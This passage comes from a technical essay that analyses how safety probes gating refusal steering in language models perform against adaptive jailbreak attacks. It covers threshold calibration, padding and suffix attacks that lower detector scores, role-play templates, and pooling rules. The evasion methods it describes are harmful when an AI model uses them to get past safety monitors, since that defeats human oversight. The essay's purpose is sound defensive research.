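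Tries at the same request are rarely independent, though. If the gate has no random component, the same prompt always gets the same score, so the attacker has to reword the request for each new try. The rewordings share a subject and a purpose, which tends to keep their scores close together. A 5% miss rate could mean that every request has a 5% chance of getting through on each try, or that 5% of requests always get through and the rest never do. In the second case, retrying doesn't help the attacker.

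Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They give each request its own success rate p, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After N tries, the share of requests that have still not succeeded is the average of (1 − p)^N, which for large N is approximately

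Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under the beta model, this share shrinks as a power of N, which is slower than the exponential decline that independent tries at a single common rate would produce. If α is 0.5, for example, the attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the share.

The table compares three ways of getting the same 5% success rate on the first try. The middle column uses α = 0.5 and β = 9.5.

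| Tries | Every request has a 5% chance per try | Chances vary between requests | 5% of requests always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 71% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 5% |

Published results for whole systems look more like the middle column. They come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the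 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after about eight.

Correlation between tries slows the attacker down, but success rates over many tries are still far higher than single-try rates. It also makes tests with few tries misleading. Feng and colleagues ran several jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests, with up to 1,000 tries at each. A simple forecast from the first 100 tries assumes that any request that has not yet succeeded never will. Its predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for the beta model. The number of tries also affected which attack was stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that made random changes to the text did worse than a specially trained attack model on the first try, but was doing better by the 15th.

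Repeated tries alone can produce a shift like the one in the invented example. Suppose that the scores of different wordings of the same request have a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of 20 random wordings would be about 0.9 below that request's average, and the lowest of 1,000 about 1.6 below. An attacker who tries enough wordings could therefore get a shift of 1.5 without knowing anything about the gate, provided the low-scoring wordings still get the model to answer the request.

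This calculation assumes that the attacker ignores the results of earlier tries, but an attacker can learn from them. A refusal suggests that the last wording scored above θ, while an answer shows that the gate either stayed off or fired without effect. The attacker can drop changes that didn't help and build on those that did, so later tries can have a better chance than the first. However, the attacker may not be able to tell whether steering caused a refusal, because the model also refuses some prompts without it.

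In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek considered it unrealistic to assume that attackers know a classifier perfectly, and asked whether its answers alone reveal enough to evade it. They found efficient methods for evading linear classifiers using these answers and demonstrated them on spam data. A logistic probe is also linear, but in the model's hidden state, which an attacker can influence only by changing the text, so their guarantees don't apply directly to a gate. Their results still show that hiding θ and the probe's weights may not be enough to prevent evasion when anyone can see which prompts the system refuses.

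### Classification as a game

Spam filters faced this problem long before language models did. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter adds up a score for the words in a message and compares the total with a threshold. The adversary knows the filter and incurs a penalty for each change to a message, such as one unit for each added word. For each spam message that the filter would catch, the adversary finds the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the value of getting the message through. According to the paper, a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product. The adaptive detection rate includes the same condition.

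Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. They set the filter for three different penalties on blocking a legitimate message, relative to missing spam, and let the spammer add up to 20 words.

| Cost of a false alarm, in misses | Spam missed, unaltered | Spam missed, altered | Altered spam missed by a filter that expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 481 | 93 |
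| 100 | 124 | 481 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 481 | 164 |

The choice of threshold made a clear difference on unaltered spam, but the ordinary filter missed every altered spam message at all three settings. Because only the spam had changed, the filter blocked the same one or two legitimate messages as before, so a developer who monitored complaints from legitimate senders would have noticed nothing wrong.

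The filter in the last column checks whether a spammer could have produced a given message by easily altering a more obvious piece of spam. It does well because it is built with exact knowledge of the spammer's strategy and of how difficult each change is, and because the spammer doesn't expect it. When the game continued for several rounds, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. The words that spammers added to look innocent became suspicious, so they switched to others, and the first set gradually became useful again.

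*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that people will respond to the classifier. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, the Contestant, sees it and may change their features at a cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. If the cost is separable, meaning that it depends on the difference between a value for the new state and a value for the old one, the Jury's best response is to set a threshold on that value and shift it by the amount that people are willing to change the value.

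Their running example is a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict a child's success. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 50 books, and parents will buy up to 20 more to get a child in. The school can require 70 books. Only families that started with at least 50 can reach that number, so the school admits the same children as it would have if nobody had bought books.

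Lowering θ by 1.5 in the invented example is the same adjustment and restores the original miss rate. But the school avoids extra errors only because the families it wants to admit also buy the books. Most people with harmless questions don't reword them in advance to suit a gate. Some will rephrase after a refusal, which makes the false alarm less harmful but doesn't prevent it. Lowering the threshold to catch attackers who adapt therefore causes more false alarms for harmless users who don't.

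Even a rough estimate of how far attackers can lower their scores also helps. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They gave their algorithm a deliberately inaccurate estimate of how hard it was for spammers to adapt, and it still beat a standard classifier once spammers adapted even slightly. A developer who guesses that attackers can lower scores by 1 when the true figure is 1.5 may likewise do better than one who assumes they can't lower them at all.

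For more general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar conjecture, that finding a local optimum is also hard. These results are about choosing among all possible classifiers, whereas a developer who keeps the same score and adjusts only θ can try every threshold. The hard parts are designing a better score and working out how far an attacker can lower the existing one.

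Other theoretical work recommends an unpredictable threshold. In the model of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the defender should choose at random among several threshold rules, and the attacker should imitate normal behaviour where the payoff is highest. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also derives a randomised operating point. But if the gate draws a new θ for every prompt, an attacker can resend a borderline prompt until a high θ comes up. Keeping the same random θ for each user would prevent this only if the attacker can't open more accounts.

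Dalvi and colleagues' most important assumption is that only the malicious side changes its behaviour, which fits prompts well. The assumption that attackers fully know the classifier is realistic if the developer publishes the model and the gate, but it overstates what they know if both are available only through an online service. Hardt and colleagues don't think secrecy is a robust defence, since details may leak and outsiders can learn from the outcomes.

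The assumptions about the attacker's penalty for each change fit language models worst. In the spam game, each change has its own penalty and its own effect on the score, and both are summed across changes. In a language model, the effect of one word on the hidden state depends on all the words around it, and nobody knows how much each rewording damages the answer. The models are therefore a better guide to which error rates an attack will change than to how much it will change them.

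### Detecting manipulation instead of harm

If attackers have to distort their prompts to get past the gate, a second detector could perhaps look for the distortion, but attackers may be able to evade that detector too. Researchers tried this approach for years with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such detectors and found ways around all of them. The detectors relied on traits that turned out not to be essential to altered images.

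Tramèr (2021) gives a reason to expect this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He considers a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. He proves that such a classifier can be used to build one that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

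The construction takes an input that someone has altered by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the input, the construction uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the construction searches everything within ε/2 of the altered input for a point that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that distance. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no new training data. As Tramèr notes, current robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing time, so it would be surprising if a slow search were all they needed.

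Tramèr used this to check whether the claims for 14 published detectors were plausible. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks where the best existing one reached 30%. He attributes such results mainly to testing on fixed attacks and then concluding that the detector would stop all attacks. He also had to leave out papers that reported only an AUROC, because it gives no useful bound on worst-case performance.

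The theorem assumes that the distance measure satisfies the triangle inequality, which the ε/2 + ε/2 step uses, and that every altered version within the allowed distance has the same correct label. Both assumptions are reasonable for small changes to an image's pixels. For prompts, the second fails if distance is any simple count of changed words. Changing a word or two can make a harmless question harmful, as in XSTest's matched pairs, while an attacker can rewrite a whole paragraph and keep its meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a robust gate is impossible. But it makes it hard to believe that spotting manipulated prompts is an easy substitute for recognising harmful ones, so reports of near-perfect detection of manipulation on fixed attacks deserve some scepticism.

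### What fixed prompts still measure

A ROC curve from fixed prompts is still useful when attackers adapt. Its detection rates no longer hold, but its false-alarm rates are right for every θ if the developer has sampled real traffic, including sensitive prompts.

The other half describes people who send a harmful request as they would naturally phrase it and give up when the model refuses. It also describes people who copy a jailbreak from the internet unchanged, if the test includes that jailbreak. These two groups may well make up most of the people who send harmful prompts. If everyone's requests count equally, detector A above misses fewer harmful prompts than detector B as long as less than about 58% of them come from attackers who adapt. A developer who expects mostly casual misuse would therefore be right to choose A, even though it performs very poorly against a determined attacker.

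Results on fixed prompts can also rule out a gate. An attacker can always send the original wording, so if a gate misses a prompt in a static test, it will miss the same prompt from an attacker. If the unsteered model answers that prompt, adaptation can only add to the attacker's successes. A static test takes little work, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. But an adaptive test's result depends on the attackers' skill and effort, and a weak attack can make a poor gate look strong. Tramèr suspects this happened with some of the detectors that developers tested adaptively.

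Static ROC curves are hardest to justify where harm is concentrated. Someone planning a serious crime has more reason to keep trying than someone who is curious, so attackers who adapt may send a small share of the harmful prompts but cause a large share of the damage. Once a skilled attacker publishes a wording that gets past the gate, people who would never have adapted can paste it in, and the miss rate for casual users starts to rise toward the rate for adaptive attackers.

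## What adaptive tests found, and when moving the threshold helped

When an attacker gets harmful prompts past a gate, the developer needs to know where those prompts scored. If they scored below θ but still well above ordinary harmless prompts, the threshold was too high, and lowering it will catch them with few extra false alarms. If they scored among the harmless prompts, the score no longer separates the two groups, and lowering θ mostly adds false alarms. Attack success rises in both cases, so a developer who sees only that number can't tell which problem to fix.

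Determining whether the threshold is at fault requires scores for the altered harmful prompts and for harmless prompts on the same scale. Bosco and Srinivasan report both sets of scores for two attacks on their gate for Falcon-Mamba-7B, and the threshold was at fault each time.

### Two attacks that beat the default cutoff

The simpler attack added harmless sentences to a harmful request and required no access to the detector. It worked because the probe averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt, so harmless text dilutes the evidence of harm. With two added sentences, the gate still fired, and 2.5% of attacks succeeded. With four, it fired on 81% of prompts, and 19% of attacks succeeded. With eight, it fired on 6%, and 90% succeeded. When the gate didn't fire, the model nearly always gave a harmful answer, because its own training rarely made it refuse these prompts.

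The gate used the conventional cutoff of 0.5, which is zero on the probe's raw score s. Padding lowered the scores of harmful prompts from about 7.9 to about −3.8, just below the cutoff. Harmless prompts scored around −23.7, so the two groups were still far apart, although the gap had shrunk from more than 31 points to about 20.

Bosco and Srinivasan then calibrated the threshold on benign prompts, allowing false alarms on at most 1% of them, which put it at about −18. At that threshold the gate caught every padded prompt they tested, with up to 256 added sentences.

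The other attacker knew the detector and could read its score. It searched for a suffix, a string added to the end of a prompt, that lowered the score on one set of harmful prompts, then added that suffix to others. The gate fired on every harmful prompt without the suffix and on none with it. Attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same rate as with no defence. With the benign-calibrated threshold, the gate again caught every prompt.

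| Prompts | Typical raw score | Flagged at 0 (default) | Flagged at −18 (benign-calibrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unaltered | 7.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, with padding | −3.8 | 6% | 100% |
| Harmful, with suffix | −7.7 | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless | −23.7 | at most 1% | 1% |

A static test would not have led a developer to choose −18. Without an attack, the gate makes almost no errors at any cutoff in the wide gap between the two groups, so F1 and expected cost barely change across it. Applying the cost rule to the probe's output probabilities can even move the cutoff in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with one harmful prompt in a thousand, the rule raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.91, which is 2.3 on the raw scale. A raw score of −18 corresponds to a probability of about one in 66 million, which a developer who trusted the probe's probabilities would not choose as a cutoff.

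The budget rule puts θ at the edge of the harmless scores, so an attacker has to move a typical harmful prompt's score by about 26 points instead of 8. When a gate separates harmful from harmless test prompts this well, the choice of θ hardly matters for ordinary users or casual misuse, but it determines how far an attacker has to move the score.

### How secure the lower threshold is

The suffix lowered the score by about 15.5 points, or 60% of the distance to the benign-calibrated threshold. The search looked for the lowest possible score instead of stopping at the default cutoff, which makes the result more convincing than a test on prompts that scored just below zero. But the search ran for a fixed number of rounds, and Bosco and Srinivasan don't report a longer one against the new threshold. The 100% detection rate at −18 is therefore an upper limit on what the gate would achieve against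 an attacker who searched longer.

They acknowledge a similar weakness in the padding result. Ordinary harmless sentences didn't bring the average below −18, but text an attacker chose for its very low score might. Their answer is to give the most harmful tokens more weight when pooling the token scores, which changes the score rather than the threshold.

The result for long padding is also unclear. Bosco and Srinivasan explain that the average stops falling because it approaches the padding's own score, and they report that it levels off near zero. This is hard to reconcile with the −3.8 they give elsewhere, although both figures are far above −18. They also list a setting that limits the probe's average to 128 prompt tokens. If this limit applied here, most of the 256 sentences never reached the probe, and the test shows little about very long prompts.

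### What the repair costs harmless users

Bosco and Srinivasan don't say which harmless prompts they used to set the new threshold, which makes its 1% false-alarm rate hard to interpret. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a centre of −23.7 with 1% above −18 implies a standard deviation of only about 2.4. That would be a surprisingly narrow spread for the varied requests real users send.

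The same paper gives reason to expect more over-refusal on sensitive prompts. At the default cutoff, the gate already flagged 21% of OR-Bench-hard, and a lower cutoff can't flag fewer. Bosco and Srinivasan didn't measure over-refusal on that set at a cutoff of −18.

Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard could be very high at the lower cutoff of −18. Suppose the raw scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. If 21% of them are above the default cutoff of 0, their mean is about −8, and 84% are above −18. The earlier formula then gives an over-refusal rate of about 89%, compared with the 46.3% that Bosco and Srinivasan measured at the default cutoff. With a standard deviation of 30, the gate would still flag 42% of the set. The real distribution may be very different, but the cutoff moved by 18 points, so it would be optimistic to assume that few sensitive prompts score between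 the two cutoffs.

If a long padded prompt scores about the same as its padding, and still scores above −18, the gate might also flag the padding by itself, which would be a false alarm on harmless, ordinary text. However, the padding may score higher after a harmful request than it does alone, because a token's hidden state depends on the text before it. Scoring harmless requests with the same padding would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report those scores.

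Lowering the threshold fully restored detection on two attacks that had almost completely defeated the gate. On this evidence, a developer could reasonably adopt a threshold calibrated on benign prompts, but only after checking it on real traffic and sensitive prompts. If the 1% false-alarm rate rises to 20% or 50% on those, the gap between −3.8 and −23.7 is less useful than it appears.

### Where the score itself may have failed

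A well-known role-play template cut the RWKV-6 gate's detection of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, although nobody had adapted the template to the gate. The probe's average output fell from 1.000 to 0.011. Bosco and Srinivasan also tried a detector they had trained on Llama 3.1 8B and mapped into RWKV-6's activations. Its average output fell from 0.994 to 0.000 on the same prompts. They conclude that the template changes how the model represents the request, rather than exploiting a quirk of one classifier.

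This may well be right, but it doesn't show that the score stopped separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. An output of 0.011 corresponds to a raw score of about −4.5. On Falcon-Mamba, a prompt with that score would have been below the default cutoff but far above the benign-calibrated one. Two detectors can also fail together because both cutoffs are too high. To tell whether the score or the cutoff failed on RWKV-6, a developer would need the scores of harmless prompts, both plain and inside the same template, and the detection rate at a threshold set from those scores. Bosco and Srinivasan report neither for this template, so a failure of the score is plausible but unconfirmed.

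Even a perfect threshold would have prevented only some of the successful role-play attacks. The attack succeeded 19.0% of the time when the gate did not fire. When Bosco and Srinivasan bypassed the gate and applied the refusal vector to every prompt, the rate fell to 8.0%. A gate that caught all of these prompts would therefore have cut the success rate by 11 points, and stopping the remaining 8% would have required another defence.

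The evidence that recalibration can fail is stronger for JBShield. Derya and Sunar assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and raised attack success from a reported 0% to 46.2% on average. They found that recalibration did not repair the defence.

### Attacks tuned to the steering

An attacker can also try to overcome the steering instead of avoiding the gate. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this by switching the steering on for every prompt while an automated attack searched for suffixes. This attacker knows the refusal direction, the layers where the software adds it and how strongly it is added. Bosco and Srinivasan then tested the finished suffixes against the gate as a developer would deploy it.

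On Falcon-Mamba, the gate fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and attack success was 1.0%, compared with 15.0% without a defence. Bosco and Srinivasan describe this as holding against an attacker who tunes prompts to the defence. But that attacker searched for prompts that would get an agreeable answer from the steered model, without trying to lower the detector's score. When an attacker did target the score on the same model, the gate's firing rate fell to zero at the default cutoff. The gate's resistance to adaptive attacks therefore depends almost entirely on which part of it the attacker tries to beat.

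The attack tuned to the steering was also weaker than one tuned to the plain Falcon-Mamba model, whose suffixes succeeded 22.0% of the time without a defence and 6.0% with the gate. An attacker can use whichever suffix works best, so the 1.0% figure understates the risk even for this family of attacks.

The result was different on Mistral-7B. Suffixes tuned to the steered model also happened to lower the detector's scores at some layers, so the gate applied the steering at fewer layers. Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the test with three random seeds, for a total of 300 results. Suffixes tuned to the plain model had succeeded against the gate 3.7% of the time, while those tuned to the steered model succeeded 15.3% of the time. If the 300 results are independent, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 2% to 6% and 12% to 20%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

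The rise to 15.3% is serious because, by the same measure, the suffixes tuned to the plain model succeeded only 17.7% of the time without any defence. The gate had reduced this fairly weak attack to almost nothing, and adaptation undid most of that reduction.

Steering was still effective when applied to every prompt, with the adapted suffixes succeeding only 2.3% of the time. The attack exploited the gate's selectivity by getting the software to steer less. Lowering θ until the gate fired on every prompt would therefore have reduced attack success from 15.3% to about 2.3%, but the model would also have refused 69% of harmless XSTest questions, as it does when steering is always on.

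An intermediate threshold might recover most of the protection with modest drawbacks. On Falcon-Mamba, the wide gap between harmful and harmless scores made this possible. Bosco and Srinivasan don't give these scores for Mistral, so it isn't clear whether the adapted prompts scored in the same range as harmless ones or only dropped below 0.5 at some layers. They also didn't test Mistral against the attack that directly targets the detector. The 15.3% came from an attacker who weakened the gate by accident, and an attacker who tried to weaken it would probably do better.

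### Why the judges disagreed

The percentages for Mistral in the previous section come from ShieldGemma, a model that labels responses as safe or unsafe. The results were much worse with Llama Guard, the judge that Bosco and Srinivasan use for most of their results. The table shows the first seed, with 100 prompts per row.

| Suffixes tuned to | Defence | Attack success, Llama Guard | Attack success, ShieldGemma |
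|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | None | 41% | 16% |
| Plain model | Gate | 18% | 5% |
| Steered model | None | 42% | 16% |
| Steered model | Gate | 44% | 12% |

Adaptation raised the attack success rate against the gate about 2.4-fold under both judges, from 18% to 44% under one and from 5% to 12% under the other. The adapted suffixes worked as well with the gate as without it when scored by Llama Guard, but when scored by ShieldGemma, the gate still stopped a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

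Bosco and Srinivasan trust ShieldGemma here. The attack pushes the model to begin its response with words of agreement, and they argue that Llama Guard can count such a response as harmful even if the model then refuses. The concern is reasonable because steering often produces responses that change direction partway through. But the suffixes tuned to the plain model aimed for the same opening, and Llama Guard recorded a fall from 41% to 18% on those, so the opening words alone can't explain why it recorded no fall the next time. Perhaps partial steering leaves the agreeable opening in place more often than full steering does, but confirming that would require reading the responses.

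In Bosco and Srinivasan's own check, Llama Guard matched human raters more closely than ShieldGemma did. Two people labelled 300 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, and Bosco and Srinivasan compared the labels with stored verdicts for 97 of them. Llama Guard matched the raters' labels 94.8% of the time, wrongly counting five safe responses as harmful and missing no harmful ones. ShieldGemma missed ten responses that both raters considered harmful. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90 for Llama Guard and 0.74 for ShieldGemma.

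All 97 responses came from Falcon-Mamba, so neither judge has been checked on Mistral's responses to these suffixes. If the judges erred in the same directions on Mistral's responses, Llama Guard would overstate attack success, ShieldGemma would understate it, and the true rate against the gate would lie between 12% and 44%. That range is too wide to tell how much protection was left. Having people read the 100 responses would narrow it considerably and take far less work than the attack did.

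The disagreement affects the diagnosis less than the headline result, because whether the gate fired, and at how many layers, doesn't depend on any judge. For the padding and the suffix on Falcon-Mamba, firing rates of 6% and 0% showed that the gate had failed, without the need for labelled responses.

### BarrierSteer under static and adaptive attack

Tran and colleagues tested a related defence, BarrierSteer, against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Unlike CAST, BarrierSteer has no fixed refusal vector and checks the hidden state at every generated token, so it can react when a response turns harmful partway through.

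The check uses four small neural networks, which the software combines into a single function B(h), the barrier. A hidden state h counts as safe if B(h) is zero or higher. When B(h) is negative, the software changes the movement of the hidden state from one token to the next, called u, by the smallest amount that satisfies

∇B(h)·u + αB(h) ≥ 0

Here ∇B(h) is the direction in which the barrier increases fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. The condition requires B to rise by at least α times the size of the violation. With α = 0.1, for example, each step has to remove about a tenth of the violation. The correction is therefore larger for states that score as more dangerous on the barrier, and its direction varies from state to state.

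When Tran and colleagues used BarrierSteer's barrier only to trigger fixed-direction steering, it reduced attack success much less than the full method did. BarrierSteer's results therefore don't show how well gated steering would work with an equally good detector.

The static tests used nine published attack methods on harmful requests that were absent from training. The adaptive test used an existing attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model. Tran and colleagues kept this attack out of the training data.

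| Model | Static attacks: undefended | with BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: undefended | with BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 24.8% |

With BarrierSteer, static attacks almost never succeeded on any of the four models, so a developer who saw only those results would have considered the models about equally safe. Under the adaptive attack, success ranged from 1.6% on Llama 2 to 53.0% on Gemma, even though Llama 2 had the worst static result and Gemma the best.

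Adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap. The barriers were trained on responses to the same nine attack methods used in the static test, so the adaptive attack was also absent from their training data. Testing a fixed set of prompts from a tenth method would have helped separate the two effects. Gemma's adaptive figure is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 23 points across five runs.

The defences also ranked differently on static and adaptive attacks. SaP, like BarrierSteer, learns a boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states, but it uses linear constraints. On Gemma, it had the second-lowest attack success rate of the seven defences on static attacks, 8.0%, but the highest on the adaptive attack, 67.3%, close to the undefended rate. Directional ablation, which removes one fixed direction from the hidden state, ranked sixth on static attacks, with 13.6%, but had the lowest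 adaptive rate, 32.0%. The invented detectors A and B illustrated this kind of reversal. Directional ablation still wouldn't have been an attractive choice, because it raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 28.0% to 43.2% and lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74.2% to 49.5%.

### Stronger correction as a substitute for a lower threshold

Tran and colleagues left the barrier's threshold at zero and varied α instead. In a gate, α corresponds most closely to the strength of the push, not to the threshold θ. But a developer who raises α faces a similar question about whether the defence was set too low or the barrier failed to detect the attack. Each cell below gives the adaptive attack's success rate, then the refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions.

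| Model | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.0% / 35.0% | 53.0% / 32.0% | 64.0% / 33.8% | 67.0% / 34.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 61.3% / 15.5% | 19.6% / 21.0% | 6.0% / 65.1% | 7.3% / 57.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.7% / 43.6% | 1.6% / 43.4% | 3.3% / 44.1% | 3.3% / 49.1% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 24.8% / 29.4% | 12.7% / 60.1% | 1.3% / 69.7% | 2.7% / 76.9% |

On Llama 2, the correction was too weak at α = 0.01. Raising α to 0.1 nearly eliminated successful attacks and left over-refusal unchanged. Ministral also became much more robust between those two settings, while its over-refusal rose by about five points. Any further gain came with far more over-refusal, and at 0.3 the model refused about two thirds of the harmless questions. On Qwen2, every gain in robustness came with a large rise in over-refusal. General knowledge also declined, with MMLU accuracy falling from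 55.7% at 0.01 to 43.6% at 0.3.

On Gemma, a stronger correction didn't help. The adaptive attack succeeded at least 53% of the time at every strength tested, even though static attacks never succeeded at strengths of 0.01 or above. The software corrects a hidden state only when the barrier is negative, so one likely explanation is that the barrier often scored the attacked states as safe. If so, no value of α would have changed them. Tran and colleagues don't report how often the barrier was negative during these attacks, a figure that would test this explanation directly.

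The choice of α also affects how to read the comparison of static and adaptive attacks. Tran and colleagues say that their main results use α = 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama 2 match their results for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack would have succeeded 61.3% of the time on Ministral instead of 19.6%, and 73.0% of the time on Gemma, which is slightly more often than with no defence. A strength of 0.1 may be sensible for those three models, but if someone chose it after seeing the adaptive results, the same attack isn't an independent test of it.

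For Gemma, the next step would be to try a stricter threshold on the barrier, so that the software also corrects states that score slightly above zero. Whether that would help depends on how the attacked states scored relative to states from harmless conversations, and the published results include neither distribution.

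## Changing the score or the response instead of the threshold

When harmful and harmless prompts get the same scores, the developer has to compute the score differently or change what happens when it is high. A better score can help even when a lower θ would work, because it may catch the same attacks with fewer false alarms.

### Pooling the token scores

A probe can score every token in a prompt, and a pooling rule then combines those numbers into one trigger score. Suppose a harmful request has three tokens, with scores of 8, 2 and −1. Mean pooling gives 3 and maximum pooling gives 8. Bosco and Srinivasan propose harm-weighted pooling, an average in which tokens with higher scores count for more:

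s = Σ softmax(τs)_t s_t, where softmax(τs)_t = e^(τs_t) / Σ_j e^(τs_j)

With τ = 1, the first token gets 99.7% of the weight and the pooled score is 7.98. Suppose an attacker adds three harmless tokens that each score −9.

| Pooling rule | Request alone | With harmless padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | −3 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 |
| Harm-weighted (τ = 1) | 7.98 | 7.98 |

The padding lowers the mean below the default cutoff of zero but leaves the other two scores unchanged. Harm-weighted pooling equals the mean at τ = 0 and approaches the maximum as τ grows.

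On Falcon-Mamba, the harm-weighted score stayed at 57 with up to 256 sentences of padding, far above a threshold of 6 calibrated on benign prompts. The suffix that had defeated the mean score left the harm-weighted score at about 46. Bosco and Srinivasan then searched for a suffix that would lower the harm-weighted score, but after 200 rounds it was still about 46. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the gate caught every prompt in these tests. Maximum pooling also caught every prompt that carried the first suffix.

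These attacks failed because a token's hidden state depends only on the text before it, so nothing added at the end can change the scores of the harmful words. Placing text before the request or rewording the request can change those scores. Bosco and Srinivasan did not test rewording, arguing that it changes the request. That argument seems hasty, since people can usually ask for the same thing in different words.

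Harm-weighted pooling resists padding only up to a point, though they also describe it as immune by construction. Each harmless token has a tiny weight, but enough of them together can outweigh a harmful one. With τ = 1, one token that scores 8 among 900,000 that score −4 gets only 15% of the weight, and the pooled score is about −2. A larger τ would fix this but make the rule behave more like the maximum, which has its own problem.

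### False alarms on long prompts

Under maximum pooling, every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above θ, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger the gate about 1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would trigger it almost every time.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests buried in huge amounts of code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some of the probes have several heads that each score tokens differently, and add up the results.

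| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Same, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Maximum, used only after training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Maximum, also used in training | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Same, with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
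| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |

Taking the mean score missed nearly every long attack, although nobody had designed the code to lower the score. Taking the maximum caught almost all of them but flagged between 8% and 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the rule in the last row for further tests. It computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. A stray token affects this average less than it affects the maximum, while a short harmful passage can fill the whole window. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

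The thresholds may account for some of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues set each one on short prompts, giving false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of misses. A higher θ for long prompts might have greatly improved the results for maximum pooling. The 82% figure therefore shows how badly a threshold set on short prompts can transfer to longer ones, but not how well maximum pooling would work with a threshold set on long prompts.

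The selected probe also raised more false alarms on prompts about security than on ordinary ones. It flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.7% of short harmless questions about security and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues accepted these higher rates when they set θ, because they gave false alarms on security questions less weight than misses.

The last column of the table comes closest to the test that Bosco and Srinivasan left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and an automated judge checked that the model's answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts. The only rule that missed few of them also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless security conversations, so it may have caught them only because its threshold was low. An earlier version of the test, which gave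 the rewriting model feedback on its failures, was not significantly more effective.

This work informed the probes that Google has deployed on Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Better pooling protects against padding, whether an attacker adds it or a user submits a long document, but protects much less against rewording of the request.

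### Comparing several layers

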